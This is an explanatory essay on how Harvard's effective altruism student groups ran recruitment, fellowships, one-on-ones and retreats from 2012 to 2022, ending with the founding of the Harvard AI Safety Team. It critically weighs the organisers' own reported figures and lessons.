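# What Harvard effective altruism organisers reported about running their student group

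## The Harvard group, its authors and its first lessons, 2012 to 2017

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and then act on what they find. *The New Social Movement of our Generation*, a 2015 Harvard Political Review article by one of the movement's student organisers at Harvard, dates the name to late 2011. GiveWell has rated charities since 2007, and members of Giving What We Can have pledged at least a tenth of their income since 2009. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, followed in 2011. Effective altruists have concentrated on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction. In April 2015, the philosopher Peter Singer gave a Harvard audience a typical example of the movement's reasoning. He argued that the $100 million David Geffen had recently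 given for the naming rights to a New York concert hall could have cured a million cases of blindness from trachoma.

A campus effective altruism (EA) group is a student club that introduces people to EA ideas and tries to keep interested students involved. It runs talks, dinners, reading groups and fundraisers, and helps members think about careers. Students have little money to give and few skills that a charity could use immediately, so groups spend much of their effort on recruitment. Many of the Harvard accounts appeared on the EA Forum, a public discussion site where organisers and researchers post reports, arguments and comments. The accounts are short, and most of the writers were describing their own work. The programmes they cover seldom had more than a few dozen participants.

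Three terms have particular meanings in these posts. Elmore explains in *Harvard's Agathon Career Fellowship* that a "fellowship" at Harvard implies only an application and several compulsory meetings. It need not come with a stipend or an academic post. An introductory fellowship is a reading and discussion course of several weeks for students new to EA. Harvard Effective Altruism reports that the undergraduate group's version in fall 2025 had seven two-hour sessions, with five to eight participants in each section. The format is still spreading. In *College students*, Bluhm (2026) urged groups to run online summer versions for incoming freshmen, which Harvard was then testing. A "one-on-one" is a private conversation between an organiser and a student about the student's interests, doubts and plans. Thomas recommends it in a guide written for EA Oxford because the organiser can address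 a person's particular worries as they come up. The "funnel" is a picture of a group as a series of stages, in which many people hear a talk, fewer join a fellowship, and a handful choose their careers on EA grounds.

### Which group each author belonged to

"Harvard EA" has meant different bodies at different times, so readers often lump the Harvard posts together. Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is the undergraduate group. It began as Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, the name used in Kuhn's (2013) op-ed for the student newspaper, *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, and its early organisers then called it Harvard Effective Altruism, or HEA. Ben Kuhn ran it with John Sturm. Ales Flidr, then a second-year student, became one of the co-presidents after Kuhn, according to Flidr's introduction on the Forum. Flidr later wrote a set of heuristics for group leaders with James Aung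 of Oxford. Stephen Casper sat on the board and founded the Arete Fellowship, HCEA's introductory course, according to *Stephen M. Casper* (Abugov and Shang, 2020).

For their 2023 *Crimson* feature, *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, Scott and Wall-Feng interviewed two later undergraduate leaders: Marka Ellertson, who was president in September 2022, and Nikola Jurkovic, who later held the post. They also mention Fiona Pollack, an undergraduate who co-founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in 2022. They note that HAIST is not an EA organisation, though it shares members with HCEA.

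Eric Gastfriend co-founded the Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group in 2015 for graduate students across the university (Gastfriend 2016, *PAF off to a good start*). By 2018 Cullen O'Keefe was its president. Baron and Beal's review of that year describes it as an umbrella that coordinated four graduate-school groups and the College group. O'Keefe's plan, *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, has a narrower scope. Its first footnote excludes Harvard College, so the plan is not evidence of how undergraduates ran HCEA. Holly Elmore, Chris Bakerlee and Elliot Glazer led one of the component groups, at the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, where most of Harvard's master's and doctoral students enrol.

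Trevor Levin's group is harder to identify. The Forum profile of tlevin lists a past term as "co-president of Harvard EA", a name other writers have used for both the College group and the whole university.

A programme that suits doctoral students could easily fail with freshmen, so results from one group may not apply to the other. A doctoral student has usually chosen a field, and perhaps much of a career path, before arriving, while a freshman may have chosen neither.

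### A bad pitch and a second president

HCEA dates its founding to 2012, when it did little more than hold occasional meet-ups. Kuhn described what came next in "Student group notes", a series published on Kuhn's blog in 2014 and later as a single post on the EA Forum. Kuhn reports that over two years the group grew from one member to a board of ten, with "scores more" students regularly attending talks. The notes begin with a warning that Kuhn had run only one group, and that others might not share Harvard's problems or Kuhn's own.

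Kuhn thought the biggest single cause of the group's success was having a second president, Sturm. Working alone, Kuhn would start a project enthusiastically, hit a problem, lose heart and let everything stall. Sturm joined as an ordinary member, began organising events towards the end of the first year, and kept going through the low spells. This gets less attention than the advice on recruiting, perhaps because other groups can't copy it at will. Kuhn suggested that founders look among their members for a partner who would care about the group even when the founder did not.

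The group's best-known lesson came from the student activities fair, where it offered passers-by a Giving Game, in which a student picks which of three charities will receive a dollar. Kuhn waited for people to glance at the poster, then apologised for how cheesy it all sounded. In three hours, this attracted only one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn concluded that the idea of doing as much good as possible did seem crazy to strangers, and that his mistake was "letting other people know that I knew". Students lost interest once they saw that the organiser felt goofy.

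Later, in a dining hall, Kuhn walked up to students and held out a dollar bill, which they took by reflex, and asked whether they would like to give it to charity. Kuhn explained EA only after they had chosen. Kuhn would now call the group uncommon but never weird, and found students far more engaged. They may well have been, but several things had changed between the two occasions. Kuhn was more confident, approached students first, had a prop and was in a different room. The notes also don't record how many dining-hall students came back. The episode supports the combined advice to "approach people and don't apologise", but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the embarrassment.

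This advice also raises a question of honesty, because an organiser who privately finds an idea strange but has learned not to show it when pitching is withholding a reaction that the listener might find useful. Kuhn did not tell organisers to misdescribe EA, though, and still let uninterested students go without a hard sell. A commenter on the Forum version suggested that organisers could gain the same confidence more gently by imagining themselves as new students and asking how much they would want to hear about the group.

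On one question the group ran an experiment. A computer can vary at random which charities a Giving Game player sees, and in spring 2014 the organisers used this to compare two menus. One held three global poverty charities. The other held one poverty charity, one "meta" charity (which works to support other giving) and one charity concerned with existential risk. The outcome was whether the player left an email address. Harvard Effective Altruism's *HEA's Spring 2014 research* reports the results as relative risks, where 1 would mean no difference between the menus:

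| Change to the game | Mailing list | Relative risk of signing up (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More speculative charities | HEA | 0.68 (0.47–0.96) | 0.03 |
| More speculative charities | The Life You Can Save | 0.67 (0.42–1.06) | 0.07 |
| Added facts on effectiveness | HEA | 0.75 (0.52–1.07) | 0.14 |
| Added facts on effectiveness | The Life You Can Save | 0.80 (0.53–1.23) | 0.32 |

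Students who saw the speculative menu were thus about a third less likely to join HEA's list. Sign-ups to the list of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the global poor, fell by a similar proportion, though the interval for that result is also consistent with no effect. Only one of the four comparisons is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and if the same players were choosing whether to join both lists, the similar results are weaker evidence than a second experiment would provide. Kuhn was also cautious about the effectiveness result, noting that the descriptions with more facts were longer and may have bored people. The experiment measured only whether people gave an email address at a table. A menu that leads fewer casual visitors to sign up might still attract the few who would stay for years, but the experiment did not track how long people stayed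 involved.

### The philanthropy fellowship

Before it had a fellowship, the group relied on one-off events, such as talks by less famous speakers and dinner discussions. The audiences were partly friends whom the organisers had "dragooned", as Kuhn put it in a follow-up to the notes. In one format that worked especially well, three organisers each studied a charity and argued for it in front of a group of students, who then decided together where to send $50. But the group lacked people who came back week after week. According to Kuhn in *Student group notes #6*, the philanthropy fellowship was the event that "really got our membership going".

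Kuhn and Sturm invited speakers by email roughly a semester ahead, writing to well-known people they mostly did not know. If they heard nothing after a week, they wrote again, and often got a reply. About 20% of the people they cold-emailed ended up giving a talk, so ten talks would take some fifty invitations. Kuhn, who found the lack of replies demoralising, set targets for good emails sent instead of talks booked. In one year the group hosted more than ten speakers, including Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Kuhn conceded that the Harvard name had helped.

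Next the organisers found an anonymous donor who promised to match whatever the fellows raised. They announced the programme at every event at the start of the year, put up an application with a few basic questions and a deadline, and advertised it on many mailing lists. Applicants who seemed suitable had a short one-on-one interview, in which the organiser asked a couple of questions, mainly to get to know them, and then explained the schedule, the attendance the group expected and the fundraiser at the end. Hardly anyone failed, and Kuhn thought everyone who interviewed got a place. The form was mainly used to screen out people who wanted to promote their own charities.

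During the term the fellows attended public talks and private dinners with the speakers, and they finished with the fundraiser. The organisers did not press the fellows to give their own money, because Kuhn feared that pressure would scare students off, though the group had never tested this.

The result was a core of students who came to nearly everything. Kuhn had three guesses about why:

- **Incentive.** Dinner with Peter Singer was worth applying for, and only fellows could have it.
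- **Scarcity.** People value a place more if they believe it was hard to get, even when it wasn't. This was the reason for keeping an application process that turned away only a couple of people.
- **Early commitment.** Students are keen in the first weeks and then drown in coursework. Fellows had promised at the outset to attend the whole programme, so they gave it priority when the work piled up.

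Kuhn called these "only theories", not empirically verified, and told readers to generalise at their own risk. The warning matters because the three guesses lead to different advice. If the dinners explain the fellowship's results, a college that cannot attract Singer should expect much less from copying the format. If the promise explains them, any group can get the same benefit by asking for one. The scarcity effect, as Kuhn produced it, would last only as long as applicants overestimated the odds of rejection. It is also possible that students willing to fill in a form, sit an interview and promise a term of evenings would have come regularly anyway, in which case the fellowship identified core members more than it created them. The group had no comparable set of students who went without the programme, so its experience cannot show which explanation is right.

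In their feedback, the fellows often asked for more purely social events. Kuhn admitted that the organisers had consistently underestimated how much it mattered for members to know each other as friends.

### Growth under Kuhn's successors

By spring 2015 the fellowship was selective in practice, with 67 students applying for 24 places, according to the Harvard Political Review article. Singer's talk that April drew more than 1,500 RSVPs and needed an overflow hall. It opened Harvard's first Effective Altruism Week, which also included a careers panel, a film screening and a lecture by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The article's author, an HCEA organiser, called the movement at Harvard a success "by any measure". Eight months later GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld spoke to the same group about how and where to donate, and The Harvard Crimson (2015) described the audience as small. The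 crowd for Singer largely reflected interest in him. The 67 applications are better evidence of interest in the group, though they don't show how many students stayed.

In the graduate schools, Gastfriend had started a Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship, whose name is easy to confuse with that of Kuhn's programme. Its fellows worked in teams as unpaid consultants to large donors and produced research the donors had requested, while Kuhn's fellows mainly listened and raised money. Eight of Gastfriend's fellows served three clients in fall 2015. The following spring, 27 people applied for what became a class of 15.

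HCEA also tried to start groups elsewhere, and Flidr wrote of helping to found ones at MIT and Tufts. HCEA's organisers also volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area non-profit that works on existential risk. The MIT group had stronger and weaker periods but was large and active by 2018. The Tufts group was active around 2016, but Baron and Beal record that it faded once its two founders graduated. Student groups lose their leaders just as those leaders become good at the job, and having a core of keen attendees only helps if some of them are ready to take over.

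In a comment on a draft of O'Keefe's plan, Elmore thought the Harvard groups had been strongest when they combined plenty of public activity with a lot of behind-the-scenes work on core organisers. Public projects gave those organisers something more directly altruistic to do than plan their own careers. O'Keefe largely agreed, but thought the time would do more good if spent on the few students likely to build a career around EA.

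## One-on-one conversations and the Arete Fellowship, 2018 to 2020

The talks and dinners that built Kuhn's group took a lot of organising, and by 2018 some student leaders doubted it was the best use of their time. In *Heuristics from Running Harvard and Oxford EA Groups*, Flídr and Aung advised organisers to make one-on-ones their default activity, and to invite members for a coffee or a walk instead of waiting for them to ask. In a one-on-one, an organiser can get to know a student, explain a complicated idea with its qualifications, and recommend reading that suits their interests.

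Flídr and Aung also told organisers not to teach. They argued that essays, prepared talks and podcasts explain EA better than a student can, so organisers should direct students to those instead. After a meeting, the organiser might send three links on whatever question was holding the student up. This advice seems to conflict with the view of Kerry Vaughan, another EA writer, who had praised long personal conversations because they can cover many ideas in detail. O'Keefe noted the tension in a footnote to the 2018–19 plan. The two views are compatible if the organiser uses the conversation to find out what a student doubts and leaves most of the explaining to the reading. The organiser still has to know that reading well, since new members form their picture of EA from whoever runs the group.

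Flídr and Aung proposed judging larger projects against the one-on-ones that organisers could hold in the same time. A seven-hour project should be worth at least as much as seven one-on-ones, other things being equal. By that measure, a speaker dinner that takes three organisers five hours each should be worth at least fifteen. The comparison accounts for the conversations organisers give up, which volunteers easily overlook, but nobody had measured what a conversation was worth, and the first one with a keen student is probably worth more than the fifteenth with a mildly curious one. A group that runs no public events may also run out of people to talk to. Flídr and Aung said that they did not want groups to drop all their larger activities, and that most of their advice came from anecdotes.

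They were sceptical of events meant to introduce EA as a whole. Aung judged an outreach event by whether people in the audience left knowing if EA might interest them. Many of Oxford's speaker events failed this test, as did its fundraising campaign. Kuhn's philanthropy fellowship, however, had consisted largely of talks and a fundraiser, and Kuhn credited it with creating the group's membership. Both judgements could be right, since a talk on malaria may tell a newcomer little about EA and still give committed members a reason to come back.

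### A funnel for a few committed people

In August 2018 O'Keefe turned this advice into a plan for Harvard's graduate groups to find, develop and keep "Core EAs", roughly people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when choosing a career. To support this goal, O'Keefe cited a survey by 80,000 Hours. EA organisations had reported little shortage of money, averaging 1.3 on a scale that went up to 4. They also said they would need $250,000 to give up their most recent junior hire for three years. O'Keefe inferred that a student group would virtually always do more good by changing students' careers than by raising donations. But the $250,000 was an employer's valuation of someone already in the job. Persuading one student to change plans is worth less on average, because many who do so will never get such a job.

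The funnel came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which funds and advises local groups. CEA thought getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone on by one stage. At the top, O'Keefe wanted talks and activities fairs to introduce students to EA through specific projects and the large differences in what charities achieve per dollar. Harder ideas could wait, including longtermism, the view that the best opportunities to do good lie in helping the long-term future. One-on-ones came next. They would build friendships, and signing up for one was slight evidence that a student was reliable. After that, O'Keefe expected formal events to matter less than friends, career advice and help with following through on plans. O'Keefe admitted having no solid model for this last stage, although most of the plan's value was supposed to come from the people who reached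 it.

Elmore had doubts about concentrating on core members, writing in a comment on a draft that it "seems to make EA into a secret society". Elmore was uncomfortable with that but open to it. The alternative was to promote EA through Harvard, which might raise its standing among influential people, lead many of them to give more than they had ever considered, and attract more potential core members. O'Keefe agreed that changing attitudes to philanthropy could matter a great deal in the long run, but still ranked public work below developing core members.

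That answers the question of how to divide the organisers' time, but it does less to address the discomfort with a club whose most important work happens out of sight. O'Keefe's own history also gives Elmore's side some support. O'Keefe had come to EA through pledge work on global poverty, in which groups ask people to promise donations. This was one of the activities to be emphasised less under the plan, but O'Keefe wanted to keep some of it, partly because other core members had also come to EA that way.

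Another problem with the funnel, which Agarwalla and Khandelwal point out, is that it defines people by what they contribute to the movement's goals, especially in the later stages. Someone who gives a tenth of their income for life, but chose a career on other grounds, would not count as part of O'Keefe's core. Aung, writing later on the EA Forum as james, described a more practical problem in reply to a critic who thought student groups pushed people towards conclusions. Organisers with only a few hours a week tend to spend them on people who already agree, because talking to doubters takes longer. "It's not your job to make someone an EA", Aung advised. An organiser looking for a few committed people can easily take quick agreement as a sign that someone is promising.

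### Casper's fellowship

Meanwhile, Harvard's undergraduates were rebuilding their own introductory programme. By spring 2018 HCEA's fellowship had no central organisation or orderly set of materials. That summer the board appointed Casper as fellowship chair. Casper archived the old materials, wrote new ones from scratch and renamed the course Arete, after a Greek word for excellence and virtue.

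The new course lasted nine weeks. Each week the fellows did about an hour of reading, filled in a short online form and met for an hour's discussion over dinner. They also had social events, one-on-ones and a giving game, and each fellow wrote a blog post. Fellows had to get through a competitive application process, according to Baron and Beal, who reviewed the Boston groups with contributions from Casper. Casper tailored each acceptance letter to the fellow's application and tried to have a one-on-one dinner with every fellow.

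Arete followed much of the advice in the heuristics. Fellows learned mostly from the readings, so a discussion leader needed only a general familiarity with EA and a willingness to learn the curriculum. Arete also did reasonably well by the seven-hour yardstick. A leader who ran all nine discussions gave up about nine one-on-ones, but in a section of six, say, they spent each of those hours with six students who had prepared for it. The private dinners presumably helped make up for the lack of a leader's undivided attention in the discussions.

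Casper wrote a guide and a detailed handover document so that other people could run the course. These were useful at Harvard, where experienced organisers kept graduating, and they made Arete easy to copy. By August 2019 MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston, North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had adopted it, and at least seven more colleges planned to start that autumn. Columbia EA (2025) was still using the name when it advertised an eight-week Arete Fellowship for fall 2025. Harvard's own version had shrunk to seven weeks by the time Scott and Wall-Feng described it in 2023.

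Harvard had 45 fellows over the two semesters of 2018–19, and 43 completed the course. Casper estimated that about half were still involved in the club, to varying degrees. A large share of the spring applicants had heard about Arete from a friend who took it in the fall, so at least some fellows liked it enough to recommend it.

### How many fellows stayed

Other groups' figures are less impressive. Baron and Beal report that 68% of fellows at MIT completed the 2018 course. When the organisers surveyed the finishers, 85% expressed interest in further work with the course or the MIT group. Even if every finisher answered, those interested made up only about 58% of the people who started, and people who express interest don't always turn up. Baron and Beal themselves warned of selection bias. At Harvard, too few fellows answered the survey for the results to be usable, although many went on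 to join the group's projects.

Two universities outside Boston provide some later comparisons. At the University of the Philippines Diliman, Javier (2021) counted 28 graduates from 36 accepted fellows, five of whom joined the executive board. Yale's group reported on two fellowships it ran in 2021, the summer one mostly for incoming first-year students.

| Programme | Started | Completed | What the organisers counted afterwards |
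|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2018–19 | 45 | 43 | About half involved in the club to varying degrees |
| MIT, fall 2018 | – | 68% | 85% of finishers interested in future involvement |
| Philippines, spring 2021 | 36 | 28 | 5 joined the executive board |
| Yale, spring 2021 | – | 17 | 4 remained involved |
| Yale, summer 2021 | 15 | 12 | 6 remained involved |

In November 2022, a student organiser at Tufts who was arguing for experiments with other formats gave a much lower estimate, writing that only 2–10% of students who start an introductory fellowship engage with EA afterwards. When a reader asked for the source, the organiser cited conversations with organisers at Stanford and Harvard. The organiser added that the answer depended on whom you asked and how they defined retention, but that 10% came up most often.

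In a group of 45 fellows, Casper's "half" is about 22 people, while 2–10% is one to five. Both could be true of the same students. In an invented example, 22 of the 45 still come to an occasional dinner a few months after the course, and eight of those come most weeks. Two years later, three are running the group or planning careers around EA. An organiser could truthfully report retention of 49%, 18% or 7%.

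Timing probably explains part of the gap. Casper's estimate dates from August 2019, a few months after the spring fellows had finished and well under a year after the fall fellows had. Casper also counted involvement in the club, whereas the Tufts organiser meant engagement with EA. A student could stay engaged with EA without the club, or stop engaging with EA and still attend the club's dinners. Baron and Beal's review reported that both Harvard and MIT had found it a significant challenge to move fellows into more active roles, which suggests that much of the involvement was light.

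The difference may also be partly real. Few later fellows are likely to have had a chair who tried to take each of them to dinner, and some courses ran online during the pandemic. Casper was recommending Arete to other groups and the Tufts organiser was looking for something better, so each had a reason to believe their own figure. Casper's numbers describe a known set of people, but the 2–10% range is hearsay from organisers who may have counted different things, so it is weak evidence that Arete's retention had fallen.

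### Whether to turn applicants away

One way to try to keep more fellows is to choose them more carefully, as Yale's group had long recommended. Its organisers interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on several criteria and usually admitted about fifteen. After noticing that a few people who had barely got in were becoming some of the group's most engaged members, they checked whether the scores had predicted anything.

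For each cohort, the organisers ranked the fellows by interview score and again by later engagement. The engagement scale ran from becoming president of the group, through lesser roles and regular attendance, to dropping out and never reappearing. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

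| Yale cohort | Applicants interviewed | Spearman's rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers published these results in January 2021 and tentatively withdrew their advice to be selective. Readers objected that the data could not support much of a conclusion, because Yale had compared only the people it admitted, who mostly had high scores. One commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay among the players although teams are right to recruit tall people. The organisers replied that in the spring cohorts they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so those comparisons covered a wider range of scores. They also knew of only about three rejected applicants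 who had become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. That could mean that rejection drives people away, or that the fellowship produces the engagement.

The intervals are a bigger problem, because each is also consistent with a fairly strong positive relationship. Yale's results therefore don't show that its interviews were useless, but two years of careful scoring had produced no visible benefit, and a group with room for more fellows might reasonably stop rejecting people because of such scores. Yale decided to keep the application and the interview but admit everyone above a basic standard. The study did not test whether having to apply screens out people who would have drifted away, or makes the rest more committed, as Kuhn had suspected at Harvard.

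It also did not test the kind of selection that O'Keefe's plan implied. Yale was trying to predict who would get involved, using a scale on which running the student group was the highest level. O'Keefe also cared about skills and resources, which affect how much good a person could do once committed. A commenter suggested that Yale try scoring applicants on something similar, but acknowledged that it would take longer to find out whether the scores were right.

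### The Agathon Career Fellowship

In fall 2018, Harvard's graduate students tried their own fellowship, the Agathon Career Fellowship, which Bakerlee, Glazer and Elmore designed to help master's and doctoral students plan their careers. The organisers deliberately made it look official, with a Greek name, firm deadlines and compulsory attendance. Elmore, who later wrote a frank account of the fellowship, thought the early formality reassured applicants that it would be worth their time.

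Applicants had to say why they were applying and what they were unsure of in their careers. They also had to state a strong opinion, then argue the opposite as if they believed it. Forty-four people applied. The organisers first picked those they all agreed on, then used the remaining places to balance the group by school, field and stage of study. Baron and Beal reported an acceptance rate of 43%, which would be 19 people, and a class of 17, so two probably declined their places.

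The fellows met for two hours on four consecutive Mondays. In the first three sessions they worked through the 80,000 Hours career guide, which covers how to compare problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and how to build "career capital", the skills and connections that keep later options open. In the fourth session they split into groups of three and spent twenty minutes on each person's plans. Each fellow could then meet one-on-one with an organiser for about half an hour. CEA paid the only expense, $800 for four vegan dinners.

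The seven of 15 fellows who answered the exit survey rated the programme highly. They generally thought the company and connections were the most valuable part, though some complained of too much lecturing. Nine months later, five of the 15 replied to a follow-up email. One had realised during the fellowship that they would not regret leaving academia after the PhD, and was looking into other fields. Another had taken a job applying behavioural science to government decisions, which they had already been strongly inclined to do. A third still had no idea what to do but felt recommitted to having as much impact as possible. Two Agathon fellows also did substantial volunteer work for a regional EA conference in 2019. If the ten who didn't reply had changed nothing, the programme influenced two of 15 careers, one of them only slightly. That might still be a good return on $800 and three volunteers'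 evenings for a few weeks, but the replies can't show what the fellows would have done otherwise.

Elmore wanted to advertise earlier in the semester, before students' schedules filled up, and thought the organisers should have selected for familiarity with EA. One fellow left after the first meeting because the material was too basic, while others were still catching up at the last one. The example of Norman Borlaug, whose improved wheat saved many lives, led some fellows to think the organisers believed history was the work of great men, and the group spent a lot of time clearing that up.

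The more serious problem was that the organisers had advertised help with finding the right career, then moved quickly to how to do the most good and to the "priority paths" that 80,000 Hours recommended. The career guide linked the two goals by arguing that helping others makes people happy. Elmore had found this convincing when reading it, but teaching it "felt like I was selling a bill of goods". The guide also assumed that readers had few commitments, but these graduate students already had histories and attachments that made many of the recommended paths unrealistic. Elmore resolved to advertise any future version openly as a fellowship for finding a career that does a lot of good.

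Elmore didn't want to solve this by admitting only students who could take the recommended paths, an approach much like the one O'Keefe's funnel implied. Elmore believed that a student group should serve its members and give them a sense of community, and that targeted recruitment for priority paths did neither. Elmore still hoped to design a course that would attract a wide range of people without going far beyond 80,000 Hours' research, though that research had little to offer many of the people who came.

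## Retreats and the decision to build a separate AI safety group, 2021 to early 2023

Four Mondays of career discussion seem to have changed few of the Agathon fellows' plans. Trevor Levin, later a co-president of Harvard EA, thought discussion courses in general had this weakness. In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, 2022), Levin argued that students in a classroom are used to engaging with ideas without treating them as reasons to act. Levin thought a weekend away gives them time to consider their own plans and talk to people who have already changed theirs, and therefore wanted university groups to make retreats a top priority, perhaps the top one.

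The idea came from one-on-ones at EA conferences, where people repeatedly told Levin that they had more or less accepted EA's reasoning about which problems mattered most, carried on with their existing work, and then changed course after a retreat. Levin thought this happened because high-achieving students choose careers largely according to the kind of person they think they are. Levin had arrived as a "public policy generalist" and had needed to feel safe before giving that up. But people who tell such stories at an EA conference have stayed involved, so Levin was much less likely to meet someone who had lost interest after a retreat.

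Levin recommended that newcomers make up less than half of attendees, that everyone stay at least one night and preferably two, and that the schedule leave plenty of time for walks in pairs. A newcomer at such a retreat spends a weekend outnumbered by committed members in what Levin called "a self-contained social world". This may help people act on beliefs they already hold, but it also makes it hard for them or the organisers to tell how much the arguments, rather than the company, changed their minds.

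### What one weekend cost and changed

A reader, michaelchen, asked how long a retreat took to organise, whether a series of one-on-ones could provide most of the same benefit, and how many people changed their plans. The reader had made many connections at retreats and conferences but had not become much more ambitious or productive.

Levin answered with figures from Harvard EA's retreat that spring, which had 50 registrations and about 32 attendees. Booking the retreat centre took three or four hours, writing to attendees took five or six, and planning the programme took about two. Levin guessed, "not with much confidence", that 5–10% of attendees could have a major shift in priorities. Levin thought walks on campus were the nearest substitute but would not deliver 80% of a retreat's value, even per hour of an organiser's time.

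For 32 attendees, 5–10% is two or three people, so ten to twelve hours of planning would be three to six hours for each person who changed priorities. The retreat was a good use of time by Flídr and Aung's seven-conversations test if a dozen one-on-ones would have led fewer than two people to change priorities.

The planning hours do not include the weekend itself, which ran from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon. If three organisers each spent 25 waking hours there, the total rises to at least 85 hours, or roughly 30 to 45 for each changed person. Some of those hours were spent in one-on-ones, so it is too harsh to count them all against the retreat. Levin also admitted to having a head start. A month earlier, Levin had run a policy retreat in Washington that took about 35 hours to arrange. The Harvard team already had workshops prepared, and the centre provided the food.

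The 5–10% figure is much less certain than the hours. Levin gave no count of attendees who had changed their plans, and seems to have relied on general impressions and personal experience. One retreat had made organising EA groups one of Levin's top two priorities, and another had moved Levin from biosecurity towards AI policy or EA organising. Levin's example of a major shift was a student who starts out liking EA as a way to think about climate policy and ends up alarmed about existential risk. The student's new priorities may not last until they choose a job.

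Attendees paid nothing, which was becoming controversial. Six days after Levin's post, Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, warned that people often saw EA spending as wasteful and self-serving, although Rosenfeld thought the spending was probably very good overall. Levin replied with results from an anonymous survey at the Harvard retreat that asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how uncomfortable the spending made them. The 18 answers had a mean of 3.1 and a median of 3, and the most common answer was 1. Another reader suspected that the one person who answered 9 had read the scale backwards, and Levin thought that was quite possible. Reversing that answer would lower the mean to about 2.7.

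No respondent mentioned money when asked for an overall opinion or for improvements, and several of the improvements they suggested would have cost more. Levin called the data "obviously flawed" because everyone in the sample had accepted a free retreat, and concluded only that the spending had not alienated the people who came. About 14 attendees did not answer. Rosenfeld was also worried about how EA looked to people who would never have come, and the survey could not reach them.

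In August 2023 Levin stopped endorsing the original post. Retreats had turned out to be more costly than Levin realised, and Levin now thought they needed a specific purpose and audience, such as students interested in AI policy who wanted to meet people working on it. Partly because of the success of another Harvard group, which had centred its meetings on research papers, Levin also concluded that university groups should mainly encourage students to learn a lot and become excellent at something the world needs.

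### How HAIST began

Alexander (Xander) Davies founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022. AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Davies told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that HAIST was an attempt to create the intellectual community Davies had wanted when the arguments about AI risk came up during machine learning research.

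Harvard's organisers had already spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk. They gave away copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners. Davies then emailed individual invitations to students who were already interested in AI safety, and followed up with all of them. Most had read *The Precipice*, completed the Arete Fellowship or taken part in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of AI. Nearly all of them joined. Davies credited the earlier outreach with a big part of HAIST's success and thanked Levin, Pollack and Jurkovic, saying the group would not have existed without them.

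Davies explained why HAIST should be separate even though the existing groups had found these students. A group devoted to AI safety could have a more focused mission. It could also include people with different motives, so a student who found alignment fascinating would not first have to accept EA's views on how to do good. And it could pitch AI safety differently, as one of the most interesting problems as well as one of the most important. HAIST's website and meetings therefore focused on research, with little about existential risk in general. Davies thought this would help members build skills and credibility for technical jobs, and create a healthier atmosphere than meeting to talk about frightening things.

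The group met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. Members had no reading to do beforehand, so busy students could come unprepared. They read research papers silently in the room, often from printed copies, and then discussed them. Davies wrote in a comment that the silent reading often took up more than half of the two hours. Flídr and Aung had told organisers to rely on good essays to teach students, but that only works if students read them, and HAIST made sure they did. An organiser could plan a session by choosing a few papers, though this required someone who knew the field well.

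Davies also suspected that small things mattered a lot. Before most meetings, Davies messaged most members, especially those who might not otherwise come, and asked people to say if they would be absent. The food was good and the room was nice. Guest lectures were enjoyable but optional, and mainly showed newer members that AI safety researchers existed.

HAIST used "considering career in alignment" as a rough condition of entry. In a later comment, Davies made it sound stricter, describing the team as being for people already planning to enter the field after graduating. Three months after the start, HAIST had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. The entry condition largely explains that high share. Davies did not report how many members had been undecided before they joined, which would be more informative. One reader asked how the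 group would have fared without the first stage of outreach. Davies could hardly have sent the same invitations without it, because the outreach had shown which students to invite.

Davies acknowledged that students whom HAIST introduced to AI might later use what they had learned to build more powerful and harmful systems, a risk that ordinary EA groups face to a lesser degree. To reduce it, the group aimed its engineering training at students who had already taken an introductory course covering the dangers.

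### Two large groups by December 2022

HAIST soon had much more money than earlier Harvard programmes. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy, which funds EA and AI safety work, recommended a $250,000 grant to rent and refurbish an office for HAIST for one year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. That was about 300 times what the Agathon organisers had spent on their four dinners. The grant went to CEA, so HAIST still relied on EA institutions even though its mission and pitch were separate from EA.

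That fall the organisers expanded from a weekly meeting of about 15 Harvard and MIT students into two large groups, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). They described the first three months in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). More than 230 people applied for their introductory course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending in early December. Two smaller courses on AI governance, which covers policy and regulation, had kept 14 of their 15 participants. The organisers also matched 20 students with research mentors and ran two retreats for 85 people in total. Several participants at each retreat said they were significantly more likely to pursue work on AI safety afterwards.

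The introductory course lost more than half of its participants before the end of term, whereas Arete, a much smaller course, lost only two of 45. A commenter on the update suggested that the AI safety sections, with about ten people each, might have been too big. The commenter also suspected that the governance students had mostly been interested in the subject already, which would have made them less likely to leave.

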